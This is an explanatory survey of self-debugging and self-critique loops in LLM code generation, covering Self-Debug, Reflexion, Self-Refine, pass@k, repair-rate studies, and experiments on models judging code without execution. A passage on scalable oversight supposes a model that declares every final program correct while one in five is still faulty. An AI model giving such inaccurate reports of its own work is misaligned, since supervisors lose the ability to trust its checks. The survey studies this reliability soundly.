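# Self-critique and self-debugging loops in code generation, and whether they need external feedback

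## What a self-repair loop is and where its feedback comes from

A self-repair loop is a procedure in which a language model writes code, receives or produces feedback on it, and revises it, for one or more rounds. The feedback may come from outside the model, for instance from running the code, or only from the model's own review of what it wrote. Early versions include Self-Debug and Reflexion, and coding agents that run their programs and respond to the errors follow the same pattern. Research on these loops bears on when a model can correct its own code without outside help, and on whether self-review is a safety mechanism or mainly a way to get better code.

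### Four steps and one bug

Suppose someone asks a model for a function that takes two lists of numbers and returns the elements they share, in ascending order and without repeats. The model writes this:

```python
def common(a, b):
    shared = sorted(set(a) & set(b))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The first line of the body finds the shared elements and sorts them. The last line turns the sorted list into a set, a Python structure that keeps no order, and then back into a list. One small check exposes the mistake:

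```python
assert common([6, 8, 1], [6, 8, 1]) == [1, 6, 8]
```

In the standard Python interpreter the function returns [8, 1, 6], so the check fails. The next thing needed is a critique, which is natural-language feedback that says what is wrong with a piece of code and why. Here it might read: "Converting to a set in the last line throws away the order that sorting produced. Return the sorted list directly." With that in hand the model writes a repaired version:

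```python
def common(a, b):
    return sorted(set(a) & set(b))
```

Liu, Xia and colleagues found this bug, slightly shortened here, in ChatGPT's answer to a standard benchmark problem (*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, 2023).

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, divide the loop into four stages, and their notation makes plain what information is available at each:

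- Generation: a programming model reads the specification ψ and writes a program *p*.
- Execution: a test harness runs *p*. If *p* passes every test the loop stops. Otherwise the harness returns an error message *e*.
- Feedback: a feedback model reads ψ, *p* and *e*, and writes a critique *f*.
- Repair: the programming model reads ψ, *p*, *e* and *f*, and writes a new program *r*.

A model is called a critic when it writes critiques. In self-repair in the strict sense, the same model is both critic and programmer, and a single reply often contains both the critique and the new program. Describing the steps separately is still useful because an experimenter can then change one and hold the others fixed. It also shows how little information the error message contains. The output of the failed check shows two different lists but contains nothing about sets, so the diagnosis has to come from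 elsewhere.

A self-repair loop without code execution or any other external feedback is intrinsic self-correction, in which the model revises its code using only its own judgement.

### Where the feedback can come from

An outside signal is information about the code that the model did not produce by judgement alone. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of self-correction research by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, similarly separates intrinsic feedback from feedback that draws on tools, stronger models or people. The table orders feedback sources from the one that adds the least outside information to the one that can add the most.

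| Source of feedback | What enters from outside the model |
|---|---|
| The model's bare judgement | Nothing |
| The model's explanation of its own code | Nothing, unless the model also sees the result of a run |
| Tests the model writes itself | How the program really behaves on those inputs; the expected answers are still the model's own |
| Compiler and runtime errors | The rules of the language, and the place where the program crashed |
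| Supplied tests | Expected answers from someone who knows the task |
| Static analysers, which look for flaws in source code without running it | Patterns of bad code that the tool's developers wrote down |
| Another model | A second reading, sometimes with extra information |
| A person | Knowledge of what the program is for |

The order is approximate towards the bottom. A static analyser encodes a lot of general knowledge about flaws but nothing about the specific task, and how much another model adds depends on what it is shown.

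Three of these sources differ in whether they reveal the bug in the `common` function. A model explaining its own code might write that the function collects the shared elements, sorts them, removes any duplicates and returns the result, which sounds fine but misses the bug. The explanation would expose the error if it included the fact that sets have no order, but nothing outside the model ensures that it will. There are no runtime errors to reveal the bug, since the program finishes without crashing. Supplied tests reveal it only if they contain the right input. Liu and colleagues show three of the benchmark's original inputs, and the function gets all three right because the sets involved happen to come out in ascending order. The input [6, 8, 1] came from a larger set of tests that they added.

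Explaining code can still help a model find mistakes. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, compare this to a programmer explaining code line by line to a rubber duck. In their example, a model must write a database query to find which customers have orders both "On Road" and "Shipped". Its first query joins the two conditions with OR. The model explains the query, compares the explanation with the question, and notices that "or" does not match "both". Its second query uses AND, which requires a single order to have both statuses at once. After seeing that this query returns an empty table, the model writes a third that correctly intersects two lists of customers. The model caught the first mistake just by reading, but it also had the result of running the query when it caught the second.

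One variant of Self-Debug asks the model to trace its program's execution step by step, but the model writes the trace without running the program. *SolidCoder* (2026) warns that models simulating execution in this way can confidently approve buggy code, and that such a loop may reinforce an error.

Tests that the model writes itself provide only partly external feedback. The execution results are real, but the expected answers can contain the same misunderstanding as the code. *Grading the Graders* (2026) treats model-written tests as suspect in their own right and cites Meta's TestGen-LLM, which filters its generated tests before accepting them.

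How much a compiler can catch depends heavily on the language. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, reports that feeding compilation errors back to a model that writes tests cuts compilation failures by 40 to 60 per cent in some settings. It also notes that this feedback is purely syntactic, so code that compiles but does the wrong thing goes uncorrected. The Idris compiler can check much more because the language's type system can express detailed requirements on a program's values. *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* (2026), a study of GPT-5 writing Idris, found structured compiler messages more effective than natural-language prompting alone.

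More outside information is only loosely associated with better repairs. *FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave five models 572 faulty Python programs with different kinds of feedback and counted how many passed their tests after one repair. The figures here are averages over the five models, which date from 2024 and 2025, and come from the paper's February 2026 revision. The models repaired 57.9 per cent of programs when given test results, 53.1 per cent when given a fixed message stating only that the code was wrong, and 49.2 per cent when given what the benchmark labels "compiler" feedback, which is the output of a static analyser called pylint. With advice from a language model, they repaired 48.8 per cent when that model had not seen the correct solution and 62.9 per cent when it had.

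One case shows why. A program called a function with too many arguments. The repair succeeded when the feedback was a test traceback pointing to the mismatch, but failed when it was Pylint's irrelevant warnings about unused arguments. The bare message led to a superficial edit. The critic without the solution wrote detailed suggestions about cryptographic keys, and the repairing model added exception handling but left the original error in place. The critic with the solution identified the faulty call.

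Even the bare message gives the model one useful external fact, that the program fails. The message was always true because every program in the benchmark was faulty. A model reviewing its own code in ordinary use does not know whether the code is faulty, so the 53.1 per cent does not measure intrinsic self-correction. Giving the critic the solution is equally artificial, since anyone who has the correct program does not need a repair.

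The ranking may also not hold in other programming languages. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) reran part of the Python study and again found tests the most useful feedback overall. It then built a Java version with 50 logical bugs, where the bare message scored highest, though not significantly higher than test results. Fifty bugs is a small sample, and the Java tests checked only whether a condition was true, so their failure messages gave the model little information beyond the fact of failure. A test that prints the expected and actual values gives it much more.

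### Counting successes, and the alternative of starting again

A unit test runs code on a given input and compares the result with an expected one. An oracle is whatever decides whether code is correct. Test suites are imperfect oracles that can err in two ways. They can pass a wrong program, as the original tests passed `common`. They can also raise a false alarm, where a test or critic reports a correct program, or a correct part of one, as wrong. For example, if the specification had left the order of the elements open, a test that required ascending order would reject correct programs that returned them in another order. False alarms are harmful in a loop because the model then changes code that already worked.

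The usual measure of success is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled programs passes all the tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing *n* programs for a problem, counting the number *c* that pass, and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. They then average over problems. If 2 of 10 programs pass and *k* is 3, there are 120 possible triples, 56 of them contain no passing program, and pass@3 is about 0.53. The measure assumes that an oracle is on hand to pick out the winner.

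The same paper introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems used in much of the older evidence. Its model, Codex, solved 28.8 per cent of them with one sample per problem and 70.2 per cent with a hundred. *Grading the Graders* has since reported all 164 solved on the first attempt without a loop, which leaves a loop no room to improve the score.

The jump from one sample to a hundred still matters because Codex made new attempts without repairing any earlier ones. Resampling means discarding a failed program and generating a new one from the original prompt. It is the natural alternative to self-repair, since critiques and revisions also use computation. Olausson and colleagues therefore count every program in the loop. Ten initial programs with one repair attempt each make twenty, so the fair comparison is pass@20 without repair.

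Whether a model can do useful work as its own critic depends on the generation-verification gap, the difference between how well it can check solutions and how well it can produce them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give this a precise form. Let *J*(*f*) be the average quality of the answers that a generator *f* produces. Let a verifier *g* score those answers, and give the higher-scoring answers more weight, or keep only those above a threshold. Then

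gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f* reweighted by *g*'s scores) − *J*(*f*).

If 40 per cent of a model's programs are correct, and 55 per cent of the programs it approves are correct, the gap is 15 percentage points. In self-review, *f* and *g* are the same model.

Checking an answer is not always easier than producing one, although *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes this advantage as the recurring finding in the literature. On mathematics problems, Song and colleagues found a gap of zero or below for their smallest models with nearly every method of checking. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that work on self-correction tends to take the advantage for granted, and cites evidence that the assumption is fragile when the verifier is imperfect. The gap, as defined, depends on how well a model sorts good answers from bad ones, but a code repair loop also needs the critic to find the fault and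 describe it correctly.

### What running a program settles

Code suits these loops because a computer can check it by running it, which isn't possible with an essay or a policy memo. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives three requirements for a good verifier. Its acceptances must track the truth, it must take far less work than producing an answer, and a generator trained against it must not be able to learn to get wrong answers past it. According to the paper, such verifiers exist today only in formally grounded domains, including proof checkers, game rules and program execution.

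Running a program is not enough to establish that it is correct. A run shows only what the program did on one input. Judging that result requires knowing the expected answer, and the program may still fail on inputs nobody tried. The first version of `common` ran without errors and passed its original tests, but it was incorrect.

It helps to check properties of the output instead of exact answers, as *SolidCoder* does when it checks, for example, that the output is a rearrangement of the input. For `common`, checking that each element is no larger than the next would expose the bug on any input that comes out in the wrong order, without anyone working out the full answer in advance. Someone still has to think of the property and try a suitable input. A proof would give a stronger guarantee than tests. *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (2026) relies on tests, acknowledges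 that they can miss bugs, and leaves fully verifying that an optimised program is equivalent to the original for future work. Such verification needs an original program to compare against, which a newly written program does not have.

### Two readings of a successful loop

Evidence that a self-repair loop as a whole produces better code is much easier to find than evidence that the model can be trusted to check itself. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), for instance, tested four models on 32 problems that models often failed, and found that all four solved more of them after seeing runtime errors and failed tests. Because the models learned from these outside signals that their code was wrong, the result doesn't show whether they would have noticed unaided.

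The second claim matters for scalable oversight, meaning methods of supervising AI work that people cannot fully check unaided. One proposal is to have models do part of the checking if they write more code than anyone can read, or code too intricate for a reviewer to follow. Supervisors would then need to know how much to trust a model's report that it found no problems.

A self-repair loop could raise the share of correct programs from 60 to 80 per cent while the model declares every final program correct. The loop would produce much better code, but the model's verdicts would be useless as a check because they don't identify the one program in five that is still wrong. To test whether self-critique works as oversight, an experimenter has to measure how many faulty programs the model approves and how many correct ones it rejects, using an oracle that the model cannot see.

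## Before-and-after tests of Self-Debug, Reflexion and Self-Refine

Much of the evidence for self-repair loops comes from counting how many problems a model solves in a single attempt, then counting again with the same model in a loop. Three papers from 2023 introduced the best-known designs: Self-Debug, Reflexion and Self-Refine. They tested models such as Codex and the first GPT-4, which are now several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The designs are less dated, and newer studies have run similar comparisons on models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

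### Self-Debug: explain the program, then judge it

Self-Debug needs no training. The model learns the procedure from a few-shot prompt, which is a prompt that opens with worked examples. One turn of the loop, as Chen and colleagues define it, has three steps:

1. Generation: the model writes one or more programs. If there are several, the system runs them and keeps one that gives the most common result.
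2. Explanation: the model describes the program in words, or writes out how it would run line by line on a sample input.
3. Feedback: a message states whether the program is correct. The verdict comes from unit tests if the task supplies them, and otherwise from the model.

After a verdict of "wrong", the model writes a new program, and the loop repeats until the verdict is "correct" or ten turns have passed. Most successful runs ended within three turns.

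The experiments vary how much the feedback message contains. Simple feedback is a fixed sentence indicating whether the program is right or wrong. Unit-test feedback adds the errors and outputs from failed tests. Explanation feedback adds the model's description of its own code, and trace feedback adds the execution trace that the model wrote.

Chen and colleagues used three benchmarks. In TransCoder, the model translates 560 C++ functions into Python, with ten tests for each. The prompt shows all ten, and the model debugs only programs that fail at least one. MBPP has 500 short Python problems with three tests each. The prompt shows one test and the experimenters keep the other two for scoring, so the model still has to decide whether a program that passes the visible test is correct. In Spider, the model writes database queries to answer English questions, and there are no unit tests.

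The model nevertheless gets an outside signal on Spider, so the Spider results do not measure intrinsic self-correction. The model first restates the question and works out how many columns the answer should have. The system then runs the query and adds the returned table to the prompt, cut to two rows if it is longer. Next, the model explains the query, compares the explanation with the question and judges whether the query is correct. For example, an empty table revealed the second mistake in the query about "On Road" and "Shipped" orders.

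The table gives the percentage of problems solved by two of the four models.

| Feedback | Spider, Codex | Spider, GPT-4 | TransCoder, Codex | TransCoder, GPT-4 | MBPP, Codex | MBPP, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No loop | 81.3 | 73.2 | 80.4 | 77.3 | 61.4 | 72.8 |
| Simple | 81.3 | 73.4 | 89.3 | 80.9 | 68.2 | 78.8 |
| Unit test | – | – | 91.6 | 88.8 | 69.4 | 80.6 |
| Explanation, with unit tests if available | 84.1 | 73.6 | 92.5 | 90.4 | 69.8 | 80.4 |
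| Trace, with unit tests | – | – | 87.9 | 89.5 | 70.8 | 80.2 |

The paper's summary reports a gain of 2 to 3 percentage points on Spider, but only Codex improved that much. GPT-3.5 gained 1.1 points, GPT-4 gained 0.4, and the open model StarCoder gained 0.2. Codex gained 9 points on the hardest category of queries. Its first attempts were usually nearly right, with a condition or a column missing. For example, when asked for countries with English and French as official languages, the model wrote a query for countries where people speak both. Its explanation of the query did not contain the word "official". Comparing the explanation with the question exposed the gap, and the second query was correct.

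Self-Debug's gains were larger on the benchmarks with unit tests. The paper's summary reports gains of up to 12 per cent, which fits the results on TransCoder, where Codex rose by 12.1 points and GPT-4 by 13.1. The largest gain on MBPP was 9.4 points. On TransCoder, simple feedback, which indicated only that the tests had failed, accounted for 8.9 of Codex's points and 3.6 of GPT-4's. Seeing the test output added another 7.9 points for GPT-4. Adding the models' own explanations raised Codex by a further 0.9 points and GPT-4 by 1.6, while Codex did worse with self-written traces than with simple feedback. Most of the improvement therefore came from the tests, and the method's distinctive rubber-duck explanation contributed little when tests were available.

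### Reflexion: written lessons carried from one attempt to the next

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, describe their method as "verbal" reinforcement. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights after success or failure. Reflexion leaves the weights alone and stores advice in plain language, which the model reads before its next attempt. The loop runs as follows:

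1. The actor, a language model, attempts the task with its memory as extra context.
2. The evaluator scores the attempt. For code, it runs up to six unit tests that the model wrote itself.
3. If the attempt fails, a self-reflection model reads the attempt, the score and the memory, and writes a short account of what went wrong and what to change.
4. The account goes into the memory, and the actor tries again.

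The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt. The memory keeps only the last few reflections, and just one in the coding experiments.

In one example of a reflection, an agent in a simulated household had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up a mug, went to another desk and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. The agent then wrote in its reflection that the lamp was on desk 1 and that it should go there first. It succeeded on the second attempt.

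On HumanEval in Python, Reflexion raised GPT-4's score from 80.1 to 91.0 per cent. On the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into the programming language Rust, the score rose from 60 to 68 per cent, and on MBPP in Rust it rose from 70.9 to 75.4 per cent. On a new set of 40 hard problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice, it rose from 7.5 to 15 per cent, or from three problems solved to six. On MBPP in Python it fell from 80.1 to 77.1 per cent, which Shinn and colleagues attribute to the model's own tests too often passing wrong programs.

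The written reflection seemed to matter. On the 50 Rust problems, GPT-4 with self-written tests but no reflection step solved 60 per cent, the same as with no loop. The full method solved only four more problems, so this is weak evidence. A weaker open model, starchat-beta, scored 26 per cent on HumanEval both with and without Reflexion.

### Self-Refine: one model, three prompts

Self-Refine is the closest of the three to intrinsic self-correction. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, give a single model *M* three prompts: one for writing, one for criticising and one for revising. For a task *x*, the first output is

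y₀ = M(p_gen, x).

At each round *t* the model criticises its latest output,

f_t = M(p_fb, x, y_t),

and then revises it with every earlier draft and critique in view:

y_{t+1} = M(p_refine, x, y₀, f₀, …, y_t, f_t).

The loop stops after a fixed number of rounds, at most four in the experiments, or when the critique includes a stop signal. The prompts include examples to get the model to point to a particular part of the output and propose a concrete change. For a function that adds the numbers from 1 to *n* in a loop, a good critique would be that the loop is slow and should be replaced with the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

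Self-Refine's main results for code measure speed and readability, not whether a model can find its own bugs. The share of programs that the model sped up rose from 27.3 to 36.0 per cent for GPT-4, from 23.9 to 27.5 for ChatGPT and from 14.8 to 23.0 for GPT-3.5. For readability, Madaan and colleagues had GPT-4 estimate what fraction of variables had suitable names. This estimate rose from 27.4 to 56.2 per cent for GPT-4's own output, though simply renaming variables can raise it.

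On mathematics problems, where an answer is right or wrong, no model gained more than 0.2 points from Self-Refine. In 94 per cent of cases, ChatGPT's critique was that everything looked good. A model has to notice an error before it can correct it. Assuming that the draft needs work does little harm when the task is to improve a program's speed or naming, because the model can nearly always find something to improve.

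The critique also contributed less than the headline gain suggests. On code optimisation, ChatGPT reached 27.5 per cent when it revised using its own specific critiques, 26.0 with a generic instruction to improve efficiency, and 24.8 when it revised without any critique. Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failed cases from code optimisation and mathematics, and most of the failures came from poor critiques. The critique put the fault in the wrong place in 33 per cent of cases and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61 per cent. The model misapplied a good critique in only 6 per cent.

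### How quickly newer models stop improving

In Self-Refine's code optimisation task, the average score over three models rose from 22.0 to 27.0 after one revision, then to 27.9 after the second and 28.8 after the third. In newer studies where the feedback comes from tests, the first revision also brings the largest gain.

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) gave seven models up to five attempts at each problem in HumanEval and in a cleaned-up set of 257 MBPP problems. After a failure, the model received the problem, its last program and the error message. The table shows the cumulative percentage of problems solved.

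| Model | HumanEval: first attempt | After 1 repair | After 2 | After 4 | MBPP: first attempt | After 1 repair | After 2 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 76.8 | 55.6 | 66.9 | 69.6 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.9 | 89.6 | 90.9 | 93.3 | 67.7 | 86.4 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6 | 84.8 | 87.2 | 89.6 | 65.4 | 77.4 | 80.5 | 83.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.2 | 91.5 | 92.7 | 93.9 | 72.0 | 85.6 | 88.7 | 92.6 |
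| Qwen3 32B | 87.8 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 70.8 | 81.7 | 85.6 | 88.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.6 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 96.3 | 63.8 | 86.8 | 91.8 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2 | 82.9 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 85.2 | 89.1 | 92.2 |

The first two repairs produced between 76 and 95 per cent of the total gain. The share of initial failures that a model eventually fixed is a better measure of repair skill than the total gain, because a model that starts with a low score has more failures to fix. On HumanEval, that share ranged from 29.6 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B to 72.7 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

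Some of these repairs had little to do with programming. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the largest gain on HumanEval, 17.1 points, partly because its first attempts sometimes failed when reasoning text got mixed into the code. In a small trial on 50 competition problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved none at first and eight after repairs. Arimbur attributes the initial failures partly to the input and output format those problems require. The larger gains on MBPP may have a similar explanation. Chen and colleagues found that over 10 per cent of the MBPP programs they examined needed only a change in the order or type of a function's arguments, and a failed test can reveal the correct order or type when the problem description is vague.

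The wording of the repair prompt also affected the results. Arimbur asked some models to work out what the error meant and what caused it before fixing it. Over two repairs, Llama 3.3 70B gained 12.2 points with this prompt and 6.7 with a plain request for a fix. Its first-attempt score varied from 81.1 to 84.1 per cent, or by about five problems, across runs with identical first-attempt conditions. A difference of one or two points between prompts is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

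*Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, presented at ICML 2026, tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 over ten attempts on four benchmarks, in Python and Java. It sampled several initial programs for each task and tracked those that failed. The first repair brought 53 per cent of the total gain in the share of tests passed. By then, programs that would eventually recover were already 46 percentage points ahead of the others. When the model saw only the latest critique, about 38 per cent of the programs that failed to recover stayed unchanged through all ten attempts.

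Showing the model the full history raised the rate of this repetition to about 49 per cent. The recovery rate did not improve, and on the hardest benchmark it fell by 7.5 points. This weakens the case for Self-Refine's choice to keep every draft and critique in the prompt so that the model can avoid repeating its mistakes.

The loop was 36 times more likely to fix a failed program if at least one other initial program for the same task had passed. It therefore mostly fixed bad attempts at tasks the model could already solve, where a fresh attempt would also have had a fair chance of passing. It seldom helped when every initial program for a task had failed.

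### Which errors the loops fix

In Arimbur's HumanEval runs, models fixed about 77 per cent of name errors, where a program refers to something undefined, and about 66 per cent of syntax errors. They fixed about 45 per cent of assertion errors, where the program runs but gives a wrong answer, and these were the most common failure for all seven models. On the shorter MBPP problems, the models fixed about 63 per cent of assertion errors.

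*Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* reports a similar order on difficult LeetCode problems. It defines a fix more loosely, counting an error as fixed if the next attempt passes more tests, even if it still fails some. By that standard, the models fixed 15 of 17 compile errors in Java and 24 of 29 runtime errors in Python, but only about a third of wrong answers and a fifth of programs that ran too slowly. Runtime errors in Java were an exception, with only 4 of 17 fixed.

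Unlike a crash report, a wrong answer does not show where the error is, and a program that is too slow may need a different algorithm. On the problem "Longest Special Path II", the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the time limit ten times in a row, passing more than 99 per cent of the tests each time. Although the feedback included an instruction to reduce the running time, the model kept revising a method that was too slow.

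Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much better at fixing wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini fixed 52 to 60 per cent of them, against 24 to 31 per cent for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini. Non-reasoning models also tended to stop improving after one or two rounds. The early finding that loops help little with logical errors may soon be out of date, because it depends heavily on how well a model can reason from a failed test to its cause.

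Ravi, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026), in *LLMLOOP*, measured the contribution of each kind of feedback by adding them one at a time. Their system generates Java code with GPT-4o-mini and passes it through five loops. The first repairs compilation errors, the second repairs failures on supplied example tests, and the third deals with warnings from a static analyser. The fourth generates more tests, and the model decides whether the code or the test is wrong when one fails. The fifth plants small errors in the code to see whether the tests catch them, and strengthens the tests if they don't. A separate set of hidden tests determines the final score.

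Averaged over ten runs on 164 problems, the number solved changed as follows:

| Stage | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No loop | 117.5 |
| Compilation errors repaired | 125.3 |
| Example tests added | 130.4 |
| Static analysis added | 130.5 |
| Model-written tests added | 132.5 |
| Tests from EvoSuite added | 132.6 |

More than half of the improvement came from getting the code to compile. Static analysis added little, since its warnings concern matters such as unused variables. EvoSuite, a conventional test generator, added almost nothing because it bases its tests on what the code already does, so a buggy program passes them. These figures depend on the order of the stages, because the compiler stage ran first on every faulty program and later stages ran only on those it hadn't fixed.

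With ten tries per problem, *LLMLOOP* solved 90.2 per cent of problems at least once, compared with 76.2 per cent for the baseline. The baseline's result was only 4.5 points above its single-attempt score of 71.7 per cent. By default, *LLMLOOP* uses the model's most predictable setting and adds randomness only when errors persist. If the baseline also ran at that default, its ten tries were probably nearly identical, and some of *LLMLOOP*'s advantage came from having more varied tries.

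### What a before-and-after score leaves out

These studies report their headline gains without a comparison with resampling at equal compute. Models would solve some problems on a second try even if they had learned nothing from the feedback. This especially affects the LeetCode study, because it deliberately used problems that models had often failed. DeepSeek-R1 had solved none of them on its first attempt in either language. In a run to calibrate the loop, it solved 68.8 per cent within ten attempts, but that run also raised the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, from 0.1 to 0.9. Part of that rise would have occurred without any feedback, because some first attempts failed through bad luck and the higher temperature made later attempts more varied.

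The stopping rule is another problem in Arimbur's experiment, the LeetCode study and Self-Debug on TransCoder. The loop ends as soon as a program passes the same tests that determine its score, so the score cannot fall. This makes Arimbur's finding that repair helped all seven models less impressive, since only the size of the gain was in question. Reflexion and *LLMLOOP* score the final program on tests that the loop does not use, as Self-Debug does on MBPP. Under those conditions a loop can lower the score, as Reflexion did on MBPP.

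Gemini 2.5 Flash's HumanEval results show how much a correct oracle helps. The model solved 142 of the 164 problems at the first attempt and later repaired 16 of the 22 failures. The tests identified those failures, so the loop left the 142 correct programs unchanged. Without the tests, the model would have had to review all 164 programs and decide for itself which to change. Even if it still made all 16 repairs, breaking one in ten of the correct programs would lose about 14 problems, leaving a net gain of about two.

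## Experiments that take the outside signal away

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a self-critique loop depends on an outside signal that shows which answers are wrong. It tested models from 2023 or earlier on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Later studies have examined the same question for code.

### What the answer key contributed

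In these experiments the model answers a question, reviews its answer for problems, and answers again with the review in the prompt, for up to two rounds. Earlier papers, including Reflexion, had reported gains on the same question sets, but their loops checked each answer against the answer key and stopped once it was right. Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without the key. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on school mathematics problems and multiple-choice commonsense questions.

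| Model and task | First answer | Loop with answer key | No key, round 1 | No key, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, commonsense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, commonsense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

When the answer key was used to decide which answers to revise, correct answers were never changed. On multiple-choice questions, learning that an answer was wrong also ruled out one of the options. Without the key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the mathematics problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a correct answer with a wrong one than to fix a mistake.

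Part of the drop in accuracy came from the wording of the review request. After one round, GPT-4-Turbo lost 3.5 points on mathematics when told to report any serious problems, but only half a point, or one question in 200, when asked to verify the answer and explain. None of the wordings improved accuracy.

A weak first prompt can also make a loop look useful. Self-Refine had raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0 on a task of writing text that includes a given set of words. Huang and colleagues moved the detailed instructions from the feedback prompt into the first prompt, and the model scored 81.8 on its first attempt. Self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1. The same could happen with code if, for example, the review prompt mentions empty inputs and the original prompt does not.

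In a 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence that models can correct themselves in general tasks when their only feedback comes from prompting the same model. But they found that self-correction can work when an answer breaks into parts that are easy to check separately, when reliable external feedback is available, or when developers have fine-tuned the model on a large amount of correction data. They concluded that the bottleneck is producing the feedback rather than acting on it.

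### Judging code by reading it

If feedback is the bottleneck, the first thing to measure is whether a model can tell a correct program from a faulty one without running them. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave three models task descriptions and correct programs, and asked whether the code met the description. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o accepted 52.4 per cent of the correct HumanEval programs. The share fell to 11.0 per cent when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix for anything the model rejected.

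That experiment included no faulty programs, so a model that approved everything would have scored 100 per cent. The follow-up, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026), paired each correct program with a faulty version and tested five models on more than 700 tasks. These are the results on HumanEval, in per cent.

| Model | Correct code rejected: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | Faulty code accepted: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
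|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 | 23.2 | 34.1 | 8.5 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 34.1 | 36.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 17.1 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 | 31.1 | 48.8 | 6.7 | 14.6 | 4.9 |

When asked only for a verdict, all five models rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs. Compared with that prompt, the most elaborate one made every model reject more correct programs and accept fewer faulty ones. This trade-off was often poor. On MBPP, GPT-4o went from accepting 19 faulty programs to almost none, but the share of correct programs it rejected rose from 35.9 to 87.9 per cent.

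Of the models' 4,190 explanations for these false alarms, 48 per cent cited a supposed flaw in the program's logic, often without giving an input on which it would fail. Another 14 per cent added a requirement that was not in the description, 13 per cent cited a supposed boundary mistake, such as using "less than" instead of "less than or equal to", 12 per cent were based on a misreading of the description, and few were about style.

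Some of the rejections may have been reasonable. MBPP's descriptions are often vague, and a model that adds a requirement may be filling a real gap. That could be why Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 58.5 per cent of the correct programs on MBPP with the simplest prompt, more than twice its rate on HumanEval. The exact rates also depend on details of the set-up. GPT-4o rejected 47.6 per cent of correct HumanEval programs in the 2025 experiment and 26.2 per cent in the 2026 one, although it was asked only for a verdict both times.

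Jin and Chen blame the request for explanations and fixes, which they think leads the model to assume that something is wrong. Another possible explanation is that their prompts ask for the verdict before the explanation, so the written explanation cannot inform the verdict. In the 2025 study, two redesigned prompts put the analysis first and dropped the request for a fix. One has the model summarise what the program should do and what the code does, and compare the two, much like Self-Debug's comparison of a query with its question. GPT-4o then accepted 85.4 per cent of correct HumanEval programs. Acceptance rose in 14 of the 18 combinations of prompt, model and benchmark, but the test included no faulty programs, so it cannot show whether the new prompts also let more bugs through.

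Older models had the opposite bias when the wrong programs were their own. In *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) collected wrong but plausible programs written by language models. On HumanEval, for instance, each had to pass at least a tenth of an extended test suite. They mixed these with equal numbers of correct programs and asked models to judge which were correct. CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5 were right about 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and too often judged programs correct. GPT-4 was right about 80 per cent of the time and did not show that bias.

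In one case, GPT-3.5 reviewed a program meant to check that every opening bracket in a string had a corresponding closing bracket. The program only compared the number of each, so it would accept a string in which the closing bracket came first. GPT-3.5 judged the program correct, even though it accounted for the order of the brackets when asked to write the function itself. More generally, Gu and colleagues found that models were no better at judging programs for problems they could easily solve than for other problems.

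When the models saw a faulty program and an input, but not the task description, they also often predicted the output that a correct program would have given. A model that writes its own execution trace can make the same mistake.

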